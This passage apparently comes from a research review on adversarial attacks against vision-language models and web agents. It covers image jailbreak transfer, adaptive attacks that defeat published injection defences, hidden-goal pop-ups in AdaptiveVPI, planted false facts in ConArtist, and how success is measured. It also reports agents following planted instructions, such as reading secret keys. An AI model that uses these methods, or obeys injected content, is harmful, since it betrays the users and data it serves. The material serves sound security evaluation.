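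Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer where it should be easiest, among four models with identical starting weights. The other three had trained on the first one's data plus some more. An image computed using the first model raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model itself. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. After three passes through the data instead of one, the model scored about 40% with the attack and about 30% without it. The attack did not transfer to a target whose connector (the part that passes image vectors to the language model) had been trained in a separate first stage.

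Schaeffer and colleagues achieved strong transfer only when they optimised the picture on eight near-copies of the target, and even then it did not transfer strongly to the model with the separate training stage. An outsider is unlikely to have that many near-copies of a closed commercial model. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and say that a different way of optimising the picture might have found some.

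They suggest that images may give the search too much freedom, since an image can vary in far more ways than a short text. This would explain why jailbreaking eight models took no more steps than jailbreaking one. The search can probably find an image that exploits the peculiarities of all eight without finding a weakness that other models share.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a different explanation. Suppose a network computes *f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is its internal representation of the input, a list of *H* numbers, and *w* is the weights that turn this into an output. Suppose a second network uses a rotated version of the same representation, with

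φ′(*x*) = *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and *w*′ = *Q*ᵀ*w*

The rotation *Q* cancels out, so the two networks give the same output for every input. An attacker who changes *x* therefore harms both equally. But an attacker who adds δ to the internal representation changes the first network's output by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · *Q*δ. If the rotation is random, the second change is as likely to help as to harm. The average size of the best attack's effect on the second network is about √(2/(π*H*)) of its effect on the first, or 1.2% when the representation has *H* = 4,096 numbers.

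Gupta and colleagues regard text as a VLM's real input. They argue that an image is more like a change to the language model's internal representation, because the encoder and connector insert vectors directly into it. They tested this by optimising text jailbreaks on pairs of VLMs and trying them on 14 others. The jailbreaks transferred, though success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target. Transfer seemed to improve when the models had the same language model, while a shared image encoder made little or no difference.

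### Wrong descriptions do transfer

Later work has found much more transfer, mostly by attempting something simpler than a jailbreak. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) try to make a commercial model describe one picture as if it were another. They alter the picture by at most 16/255 so that five open models represent it like the target picture, both as a whole and in clusters of patches. They also vary brightness and colour balance during the search, so that the result depends less on any one encoder.

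Each commercial model was asked to describe 1,000 altered pictures in at most 25 words each. GPT-4o compared each description with the same commercial model's description of the target picture, and a similarity of 0.5 out of 1 counted as success. In August 2026, the attack succeeded on 56% of pictures with GPT-5.6 Luna, 60% with GPT-5.6 Terra, 61% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 76% with Claude Opus 5 and 81% with Gemini 3.7 Flash, an average of 66.7%. Newer models also seem vulnerable, since the detail-targeting attack described earlier fooled GPT-6 Astra 68% of the time at the same limit.

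These rates depend heavily on how good the attack is. On six slightly older commercial models, Jia and colleagues measured success rates of 75.0% for their own method, and 0.1% and 0.6% for two earlier ones. Anyone who tested the models with only the earlier methods would have concluded that transfer was impossible. Jia and colleagues' rates on closed models are also higher than those Zini and colleagues achieved with access to the encoder's weights, probably because of a better search and perhaps a more lenient definition of success.

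An attack's success also depends on the surrogate and the target. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), which studies models that match pictures with captions, found that successful transfer from one model to another doesn't guarantee success in the other direction. Average success on unseen models ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on which model the attacker started with. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) asked small commercial models whether a picture and a text matched, and found GPT-5 models harder to fool than GPT-4.1 models.

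### Why the goal changes the answer

The table compares transfer results for different goals. Except in the last row, the targets are closed models.

| What the attacker wants | Targets | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen description (Jia and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56% to 81% |
| A purchase that breaks the user's price limit (Qian and Kang, two surrogates) | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35% to 41% |
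| An unsafe answer (Li and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% to 35% |
| A false belief or unwanted action on a test site (Wu and colleagues, public encoders) | GPT-4o | 10% to 19% |
| A particular action and button (Dai and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% to 13% |
| Harmful and useful answers to many requests (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Over 40 open VLMs | Almost none, except between near-copies |

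The pattern makes sense if encoders resemble one another more than whole VLMs do. Encoders trained on similar pictures and captions all learn to place dogs near other dogs, so an attack that moves a photo of a panda towards the dogs in several encoders will probably do so in another. Causing a particular click or a forbidden answer also depends on how the language model responds to the encoder's output, which differs more between developers. This explanation also fits Gupta and colleagues' theory, because the encoder receives pixels directly and the language model does not.

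The tasks differ in breadth too. Jia and colleagues needed one picture to work with one harmless request, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues needed one picture to make a model answer many harmful ones. In the agent studies, the altered picture was often only part of a screenshot. The studies also used models of different ages and different numbers of surrogates, so readers cannot use the table to isolate the effect of the goal.

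Li and colleagues' results seem to contradict the failed search by Schaeffer and colleagues most directly. They computed jailbreak images on one open model, Qwen-VL, with a perturbation limit of 32/255, and got unsafe answers at average rates of 17% from GPT-4o, 30% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% from Gemini 1.5 Pro. An earlier image attack managed 6% to 12% on the same models. But their judge checked only whether an answer was unsafe, while Schaeffer and colleagues also scored whether it was useful. The rates also varied with the set of requests, from 11% to 59% on Gemini alone.

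The success of jailbreaks that combine pictures with text varies between models. *PHANTOM* (2026) ran a fixed collection of them on 15 models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 largely resisted the method that worked best on almost all the other models, but they were especially vulnerable to a different one.

An attacker can sometimes cause a wrong action just by making the agent describe something wrongly. A seller who wants an agent to mistake a cheap watch for a Rolex needs only this kind of attack, which transfers well. An attacker who wants the agent to email a file has to convey a specific instruction, and readable text usually does that better against a closed model.

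### Queries in place of weights

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can estimate them from a model's responses. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) does this with a variant of a standard technique called simultaneous perturbation. In its usual form, the attacker moves every colour value up or down at random by a small amount *c*, and then makes the opposite moves. If *s* is the list of random signs, the estimated gradient is

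[L(*x* + *cs*) − L(*x* − *cs*)] / 2*c* × *s*

This takes two queries regardless of the picture's size. Testing each value of a 224-by-224 picture separately would take more than 150,000 queries. But each estimate is very noisy, so the attacker has to repeat the process many times. The attacker also needs a score from the model to calculate the loss.

Text attacks can also require many queries. Nasr and colleagues note that the best-known automated method makes 256,000 queries to optimise 20 tokens (512 at each of 500 steps). People usually run it on an open model for this reason. A company would probably notice a customer sending that many near-identical requests.

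An attacker can use fewer queries by combining them with a surrogate model. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) uses models' written responses to guide a transfer attack, then tests the resulting images on the ordinary browser versions of three commercial chatbots. In one example, all three described a panda as a dog. In another, their descriptions shifted away from the original bird, but only towards something metallic or scissor-like.

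The attacker uses all these queries to craft the attack, and can make them from its own account or on its own copy of an open agent before any victim sees the result. Repeated attempts on a live target are riskier because each failure may alert somebody.

### When the attacker knows the defence

A fixed attacker uses the same attacks against every defence. An adaptive attacker adjusts its attacks to the defence, which it can learn about by reading how it works or by submitting attempts and seeing what gets blocked. Many studies allow the attacker to do both.

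Kerckhoffs' principle is that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows its design. This is usually a precaution, because developers publish their methods, employees change jobs, and an attacker can infer a lot by probing.

Nasr and colleagues applied this principle to 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their main attack had a language model suggest new wordings, tried each one on the defended system, and kept the most promising for the next round. They also used reinforcement learning, gradients and a public competition with more than 500 participants. They tested text only, but the defences are of types that agents also use:

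- **Extra instructions** tell the model to concentrate on the user's request or mark which text it should trust. These are the two defences that went from about 1% to over 95%.
- **Training on known attacks** had reduced the success of planted instructions to 2% for one defence, MetaSecAlign. The adaptive attack raised this to 96%.
- **Detectors** screen the text before or after the model sees it. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against a fourth, when it could see the detector's confidence score.
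- **Hidden checks** rely on information that the attacker is not supposed to have.

Results against MELON, one of the hidden checks, allow a rough comparison between learning by trial and error and knowing the design. MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless substitute that the attacker doesn't know. If both runs call the same tool, MELON flags the call as caused by planted text. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this mechanism and 95% of the time after Nasr and colleagues gave it the paper and details of the code, so keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

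On a selection of the same problems, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competition's human participants collectively solved all of them. This comparison favours the humans, because a problem counted as solved if any one of the many participants solved it.

### AdaptiveVPI

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues brought adaptive testing to web agents with a benchmark, AdaptiveVPI. Earlier benchmarks often displayed the harmful request openly, for example in a pop-up asking for the user's files. AdaptiveVPI conceals it in a pop-up that shows only an ordinary-looking notice and a button. Only the page's code reveals where the button leads, so a defence that inspects the screenshot won't find a harmful instruction there.

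The benchmark uses ten websites, including Amazon, Booking.com, Walmart and the BBC, with one harmless user task for each. Of its six pop-ups, two ask visitors to prove they are human, two ask them to sign in, and two request a permission. Each pop-up can lead to a file download, a false sign-in page or a page that asks for authorisation. This gives 18 combinations per site and 180 pages for each of the two types of agent, or 360 in total. The agents act on local copies of the sites and use Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

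The attacker knows the site, the user's task, and the defence's inputs and decision procedure, but not its weights. It can submit up to ten versions of each page, including the default, and receives the defence's explanation or the agent's response after each one. A language model uses this feedback to rewrite the pop-up's title, text and button label, and to choose among a few backgrounds. The changes must stay within the pop-up's theme and cannot alter the button's destination or the user's task. Zhang and colleagues rule pixel-level perturbations out of scope.

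They then run the selected page three more times. An attack succeeds if, before the defence intervenes, the agent requests the file, types something into the false sign-in page or grants the authorisation. The table shows four of the defences and the average for all of them. Each pair of figures gives the success rate for the default pages, then for the adapted ones.

| Defence | How it works | Computer-use agent | Browser-use agent |
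|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.0% (default only) | 89.3% (default only) |
| WARD-2B | A trained detector examines the page | 91.5% → 96.1% | 87.0% → 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | Measures the screenshot and looks for phrases that urge action | 24.3% → 78.3% | 15.9% → 80.6% |
| DeAction | Compares each proposed action with the user's task | 60.9% → 88.3% | 70.4% → 74.1% |
| In-context defence | Shows the agent examples of cautious reasoning | 36.9% → 69.8% | 90.9% → 95.2% |
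| Average of all defences | 10 for computer-use agents, 11 for browser-use agents | 78.2% → 91.87% | 81.4% → 91.99% |

Adaptation accounts for only part of the final averages of 91.87% and 91.99%, because the default pages already averaged 78% and 81%. Most of the defences did little against the default pages. Three of the detectors never raised an alarm, and three sets of warnings added to the agent's prompt left it at least as vulnerable as before.

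WARD-2B barely helped on AdaptiveVPI's default pages, largely because they conceal the attacker's goal. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on pop-ups from Cao and colleagues' benchmark, which state the harmful request, it reduced the rate of completed attacks to zero for both types of agent.

Adaptation mattered most where a defence had worked. SnapGuard accounts for more than half of the average increase for browser-use agents. Nearly all its alarms on the default pages came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, which the pages' plain borders happened to trigger. SnapGuard had not detected the deception itself, so an attacker could get past it with changes unrelated to the deception.

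The adapted pages also worked on two other open models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. Zhang and colleagues tested only pages that had worked on Qwen in at least two of three runs. Most of these pages also worked on each model with no defence in place, so the result may reflect how readily small models obey pop-ups as much as the attack's ability to transfer. Zhang and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models.

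The researchers also tried to improve WARD-2B by training it on their attack pages. This reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but the detector then raised false alarms on 39% of legitimate pop-ups for computer-use agents and 77% for browser-use agents, up from about 1% for both. The zero seems to apply only to the default pages, since it is compared with the rates for those pages. The researchers did not give the attacker another ten attempts against the retrained detector.

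### Losing sight of the victim

Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows what the user has asked for and can see how the defence responds. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues), also from November 2026, examines what happens when an attacker practises with this information and then loses it. Its system attacks agents that use tools such as email, files and databases. It plants false but plausible facts that make a harmful step look like a normal part of the user's task, and revises them after seeing how the agent reacts.

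The attack also exploits the agent's caution, because an agent may investigate something suspicious and do harm in the process. In one test, an agent opened a table of secret keys while checking a planted discrepancy in some payment records. It eventually recognised the attack, but only after reading data it should not have accessed.

Rong and colleagues built 576 test cases around OpenClaw, an open agent framework, and allowed three attempts at each. The ConArtist attack succeeded in 32.12% of cases on Qwen3.5-Plus, 22.92% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21.35% on GPT-5.4 and 17.19% on Claude Haiku 5.5. Putting the harmful request in one direct instruction never worked on any of these models. In a separate set of 24 cases, agents used a copy of Reddit through its graphical interface. ConArtist succeeded in 66.67% of those cases on Qwen3.5-Plus and 16.67% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

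Those figures come from the practice phase, in which the attacker can see the agent's steps and its reasons for refusing. For the live phase, Rong and colleagues removed this feedback and changed the user's task. The attacker had to choose from strategies that had worked in the practice phase. The success rate fell to 3.65% when the user's objective changed and to 2.78% when the user's task was picked at random.

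A handwritten multi-step attack that did not adapt had succeeded in 2.95% of cases on Qwen3.5-Plus. The strategies learned through practice therefore gave the attacker little or no advantage once it could neither predict the task nor watch the agent. The experiment removed both kinds of information together, so it cannot show which mattered more. An attacker who can guess the task, for example on a site where nearly everyone is shopping, would presumably do better.

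### Whether to assume the strongest attacker

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be tested against attackers who know its design and have plenty of computing power. They want to find out whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. A defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against anyone with less knowledge or fewer resources, but one that stops a weak attacker may still fail against a strong one. They accept defences that would take an impossible amount of computation to break, as in cryptography, but not ones that can be broken in a day on a cluster of GPUs.

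Automation strengthens their case. Finding an attack may take skill, but reusing it takes almost none, so an average attacker can soon use what the best one found. Searching for attacks is also becoming cheap. ConArtist cost about $0.08 to $0.12 per case on OpenClaw and between $0.92 and $4.42 in the graphical environment. In both ConArtist and AdaptiveVPI, a language model did the rewriting, so neither attack required an expert to revise each page.

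A defence designed for the worst case may be too disruptive to use. A detector that interrupts 77% of legitimate pop-ups would make an agent nearly useless for browsing, and people would switch the detector off. Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose provider screens each new screenshot for planted instructions, resisted ConArtist better than Qwen did, but it completed only 41.67% of users' tasks in that test.

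Testing only against the strongest attacker can also hide a defence's benefits against weaker ones. SnapGuard reduced the success rate of the default attack on computer-use agents from 92% to 24%. If most attackers copy a page that worked elsewhere and never adjust it, that reduction would prevent a lot of harm. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that detectors are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Researchers need data on real attacks to know what attackers usually do, and that behaviour can change once a defence becomes common enough to be worth beating.

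"The strongest attacker" also combines assumptions that vary in plausibility. It is almost always reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the design of the defence, since this is easy to find out. White-box access is a reasonable assumption for an agent built on an open model, but much less so for a closed one. Knowing the user's exact task and seeing the agent's reasons for refusing are even stronger assumptions, and ConArtist's results suggest that they can matter more than the others.

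The right attacker therefore depends on what a developer wants to claim. A developer who says that an agent cannot leak a customer's files has to test it against an attacker who knows the defence and has time to work on it. One who says only that a filter reduces incidents can test it against copied attacks, provided they name those attacks in the claim. AdaptiveVPI reports both kinds of result, showing that SnapGuard stops most of the default pages but few of the adapted ones, while WARD-2B stops almost none of either.

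## What counts as a successful attack

An attack's success rate depends on which outcome researchers count as success. The attack in *AgentHijack* succeeds 84.5% of the time when scored by what the model wrote, but only 20.3% when scored by what happened to the machine.

### Five levels of success

Take the seller who wants an agent to buy a $90 kettle for a user with a $40 limit. The attack could get as far as any of five levels:

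| Level | What happens with the kettle | An earlier result scored at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed output | The agent describes the photo wrongly, perhaps as a teapot | Zini and colleagues: 94% to 98% of one model's descriptions no longer fitted the photo |
| Attacker's content | The agent states that the kettle costs $35, as the seller wanted | Zini and colleagues: 9% to 25% of the same model's descriptions fitted the chosen photo |
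| Started action | The agent puts the kettle in the basket | Dai and colleagues: the agent picked the attacker's button on a saved page 70.2% to 97.2% of the time |
| Completed action | The order goes through | Wu and colleagues: the captioner attack achieved the seller's goal on a test site 31% of the time |
| Harm | The user pays $90 and cannot get it back | None, because nobody loses money in a test shop |

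An attack can skip a level, since an agent may buy the kettle without stating a false price. Some scoring rules fall between levels. For example, AdaptiveVPI counts an attack as successful once the agent types something into a fake sign-in page, which is more than opening the page but less than entering a working password.

Which level of success matters depends on the attacker's goal. A rival who wants a shopping assistant to look unreliable only needs it to give nonsensical answers, but a thief needs it to complete an action.

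### Disturbed answers and delivered phrases

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, scored the same answers at the first two levels. Their attacker alters a picture that a user then uploads with a harmless question, such as a request to describe it. The attacker wants the answer to contain a phrase chosen in advance. The seven phrases included a web address, a request for a card number and a false claim about an election. The experiment had three steps:

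1. Compute a picture that makes a group of two, three or four open VLMs answer with the chosen phrase, whatever the question. The result doesn't look like a real photo.
2. Feed that picture to AnyAttack, an existing tool, which turns it into noise of at most 16/255 and adds the noise to an ordinary photo or screenshot.
3. Ask every model in the group 15 questions about the clean and altered versions, and compare the answers.

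Combining seven phrases with three groups gave 21 computed pictures. Adding each picture to seven photos or screenshots gave 147 altered images, and the questions produced 6,615 pairs of answers. A program counted an answer as disturbed if its text was less than 85% similar to the answer for the clean version of the image. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, separately judged how much the answer had changed and whether the attacker's content had appeared.

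| Outcome | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed, according to the program | About 4,390 | 66.4% |
| Substantially or completely changed, according to the judge | About 3,080 | 46.6% |
| Any trace of the attacker's content | 50 | 0.756% |
| The phrase or something close in meaning, such as "account number" for "card number" | 19 | 0.287% |
| The phrase verbatim or nearly so | 2 | 0.030% |

Liu and Lao describe a roughly 90-fold gap between disturbance (66.4%) and delivery (0.756%). The gap is about 62-fold with the judge's figure for disturbance.

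The 66.4% combines three models for which the program counted 98.6% to 100% of answers as disturbed (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2-VL-2B and DeepSeek-VL-1.3B) with a fourth, BLIP-2, for which it counted none. BLIP-2 supplied a third of the pairs. Its changing share also explains why disturbance rose from 50.0% with two models to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four, a rise that Liu and Lao attribute to using more models in the first step. BLIP-2 was in every group, so its share of the pairs fell from a half to a third to a quarter, which by itself would give 50%, 67% and 75%.

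It is unclear why BLIP-2 was unaffected. The test software shrinks the picture for BLIP-2, which then compresses it into 32 vectors, so the noise may not survive. AnyAttack's noise may also work better on other model designs. Liu and Lao propose an experiment that would help distinguish between these explanations but did not run it. The test may also have been faulty, since noise of this size would normally change a few words in at least some of the 2,205 answers.

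The count of 50 deliveries is also uncertain. In 31 of them the judge found only a weak trace, as when a model described a photo as a collage containing the word "PRESIDENT" and the attacker's phrase was about an election. A badly confused model could produce some of these by chance. On the other hand, the judge missed two borderline cases that a second labeller had caught. (The paper calls this labeller human, but it was Claude Opus 4.7.)

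Liu and Lao conclude that deliveries cluster on screenshots and documents, where a web address or an account number would fit in. Their clearest cases support this, including a screenshot of code that led Qwen2.5-VL-3B to print the attacker's web address. The broad count does not support it, since the rate is 0.77% for the four screenshots and documents and 0.74% for the three ordinary photos.

Results from seven pictures and four small, older models can't represent how current VLMs behave. Liu and Lao tried their most successful picture once on GPT-4o, which detected the distortion, read the code correctly and did not print the address.

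The low delivery rate also does not limit what a more direct attack could do. The first step optimises a picture for the chosen phrase, but the second converts it with a general-purpose tool that does not check whether the phrase survives. Liu and Lao attribute much of the loss to this conversion. *Image Hijacks* adjusted the picture that the model received, and made the model output an exact sentence 94% of the time with a perturbation of only 4/255.

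Liu and Lao argue that the success rates of 60% to 80% in earlier papers mix up disturbance and delivery. This criticism seems only partly fair, because many of those rates come from jailbreak studies, where an unsafe answer is more than a disturbance even if it contains no phrase the attacker chose.

### Agents that start but do not finish

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured a similar gap between starting a forced action and completing it. The benchmark uses working copies of GitLab, a site where programmers manage code, and of a forum like Reddit. The attacker can write posts, comments and reports of software problems, but cannot change the layout, open pop-ups or edit what others have written. The 21 attacker goals range from downvoting a post to deleting a project. Each goal appears with two user tasks and two injection styles, which makes 84 tests.

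A language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and decides whether the attack diverted it from the user's task. A program then checks the final state of the site to see whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Depending on the agent, attacks diverted it in 16% to 86% of tests and achieved their goal in 0% to 17%. Some of the results were:

| Agent | Began the attacker's task | Finished it | Finished, as a share of those begun | Finished the user's task |
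|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, page text, tool calls | 53.6% | 0% | 0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, page text and screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% | 60.7% |
| o1, page text, tool calls, instructions in the system message | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% | 70.2% |
| o1, the same but with instructions in the developer message | 58.3% | 15.5% | 27% | 66.7% |

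The last two rows show how the choice of measure can change a conclusion about a defence. Moving the developer's instructions to a different kind of message cut the rate at which o1 started the attacker's task by 27 percentage points, but cut the rate at which it finished the task by only one point.

The choice of success measure can also reverse a comparison between attacks. One style of injection stated the malicious request openly in the post, and the other delivered it through a link. With the instructions in the system message, the link diverted o1 in 97.6% of tests, compared with 73.8% for the open request. But the open request achieved the attacker's goal in 23.8% of tests, compared with 9.5% for the link.

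Later papers don't always distinguish between the two measures. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP's 16% to 86% as the agents' "attack success rates", although those figures include every attack that an agent began but failed to complete.

Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap to "security through incompetence". Most of the attacker's goals take several steps, and an agent can get lost during them just as it can during the user's task. They labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one user task and found that in nearly half of the cases, its first action after seeing the injection served the attacker. It then sometimes returned to the user's task, but often it clicked on something irrelevant, even when its reasoning showed that it was still pursuing the attacker's goal.

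The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o-mini supports this explanation, since both used the same kind of software but only o1 finished any attacks. The evidence from GPT-4o is less clear. Given only the page text, it completed 19% of a set of ordinary web tasks, close to o1's 21%, but it finished one attack while o1 finished 14. Memory may explain part of this difference, because o1's software kept a few earlier pages in memory and GPT-4o's did not.

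An agent protected by its own incompetence loses that protection as it improves. The rate at which an agent finishes attacks is the rate at which it starts them multiplied by the share of started attacks it completes. An agent as easily diverted as o1 that completed 90% of the attacks it started would finish 77% of all attacks instead of 17%, even if the attacks were no better. The starting rate is therefore a rough forecast of how many attacks a more capable but equally easily diverted agent would finish.

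Better software or a simpler malicious task can also raise the share of attacks an agent completes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 3.6% of WASP's attacks, but in a different browser-use setup it completed nearly all of the tasks in Cao and colleagues' pop-ups. In WASP, the Claude agents had to open a browser, type in the address and log in, and they often forgot where they were supposed to go.

Incompetence probably protects current agents much less than it protected earlier ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A model that can do this is unlikely to fail to navigate an account-settings page, so for the attack to fail, it has to reject the attacker's instruction.

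When few attacks succeed, the rate at which agents start carrying out attacks is also a more sensitive measure than the rate at which they finish them. In WASP's main tests, the attacker knows what the user has asked for. Without that knowledge, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a warning in its instructions, started carrying out attacks fell from 50.0% to 32.1%. The rate at which it finished them fell from 3.6% to zero, a difference of only three tests.

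A score of zero finished attacks means little without the last column of the table. GPT-4o-mini finished no attacks in that setup, but it also failed at 70% of the users' easy tasks. An agent that stopped immediately would be perfectly secure by WASP's first two measures, so Evtimov and colleagues also report how often the agent completes the user's task.

### One attempt or many

Success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

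1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 10% for 10 attempts and about 95% for 300. These figures matter to an attacker who needs only one leaked password, but a user's risk on a single visit is still 1%.

Attempts are rarely independent, however. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others. Its average success rate is 1% after one attempt at each scenario and still 1% after 100. Most real cases lie between this extreme and full independence. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, and one who loses their account after the third attempt will do worse.

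The success rate after many attempts can be much higher than the rate for a single attempt, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. Presumably attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. Repeated attempts still helped the attacker a great deal, even with safeguards, where the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

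A planted review can also give the attacker many attempts with no further work, because many agents read it. If 100 agents each have a 1% chance of obeying it, the attacker will get one victim on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the agents all run on the same model and have similar tasks, they will tend to obey or ignore the review together, so the attack will usually get no victims and occasionally get many.

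### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the success of indirect prompt injection in two ways. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about 0.21% succeeded. On a set of attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0%.

The number of attempts explains part of this 40-fold difference. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 0.21% chance of success, would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. The rest must come from correlated attempts or from differences between the attacks and scenarios. OpenAI's internal attacker, GPT-Red, is an automated system, and OpenAI also used this approach to train Astra to resist injections, so the model may do better against GPT-Red than against attackers it wasn't trained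 on. Gray Swan's set contains 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool-use and computer-use agents, collected in the first months of 2026. Astra came out in September, so the people who wrote the attacks probably had no chance to adapt them to it.

OpenAI also reports 99.99% for "instruction hierarchy" tests, but the attacker there is a user who tries to override the developer's instructions, so that figure doesn't apply to a planted review. Results for the two kinds of attack also differed on GPT-5.6 Sol, where about 0.05% of attacks from the user succeeded, compared with 3.77% of attacks from content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

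Anthropic assumes several kinds of attacker. One of its system cards has separate sections on outside testers, a live bug bounty (paying people for successful attacks), and adaptive attackers who target coding, computer use and browser use. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports that resistance to prompt injection improved more than any other part of agent safety. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 0% in 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test, where the rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.5%.

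Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will face, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers also choose scenarios that suit them, so their success rate could be higher.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, without the extra safeguards used in production. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

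The figure below for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from *Repeat-After-Me*, an outside test, and not from the company itself.

| Model | Attacker | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, an automated attacker | One | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Outside researchers who reword the text after failures | Repeated | 85% |

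The two Gray Swan results may not be comparable, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different versions of the test and different safeguards. The Gemini result comes from a different kind of test, so readers cannot use the table to rank the three developers.

As TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's figures, these percentages are shares of test attempts, not a customer's chance of suffering a breach. That chance also depends on how often an agent encounters an attack, what it has permission to do, and whether it must ask the user before acting.

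OpenAI tested the effect of having agents ask for approval in simulated workplaces where the difficulty came from ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, not from planted text. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to seek the user's approval reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, they fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks barely changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. An approval step could stop the agent from buying the $90 kettle in its basket, provided the user reads the price before agreeing.

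## How the assumed attacker steers research and defences

Researchers can only measure success against the attacker they assume, and they mostly build defences against attacks they have measured. They have therefore tested few defences against attackers who rarely appear in papers.

### Which attackers appear in papers

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that the four leading computer security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, and classified the 88 about attacking or defending machine learning. Two of the researchers read each of the 88 separately, answered the same 12 questions about it and then compared their answers.

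| What the paper does | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Concentrates on attacks, not defences | 72% |
| Studies evasion, in which an input makes a trained model err | 52% |
| Considers only neural networks | 89% |
| Runs its tests on images | 63% |
| Runs its tests on malware, phishing or network intrusions | 5% |
| Tests a system in real use | 20% |
| Never mentions cost | 27% |

The 20% figure for real systems is generous, because it includes ready-made models that are merely popular. The share of papers focused on images fell from more than 75% in 2019 to about half in 2021. Interest in cost grew, but researchers usually measured it in queries or lost accuracy. Only three papers gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

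Despite the paper's title, these figures do not show how many studies assume an attacker who computes gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues recorded what each attacker knows but drew no trend from it, partly because the papers define the same terms differently. For example, one paper's "white-box" attacker knows about as much as another's "grey-box" attacker.

The classified papers predate most work on VLMs. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 73 attacks on multimodal models and the agents built on them. Of the 25 that mislead a trained model through its input, 20 compute a perturbation. The other five, all jailbreaks, change how the input is put together, for example by writing a forbidden request inside a picture. Attacks on an agent's memory mostly use text. The catalogue covers only a fraction of published attacks, so the ratio of 20 to five is a rough guide, but it is consistent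 with the earlier count.

### Simple attacks on real systems

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for computed attacks outside the laboratory. They searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports at the time, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then turned to a security company whose phishing detector uses several image classifiers to check logos, login forms and other features of a page.

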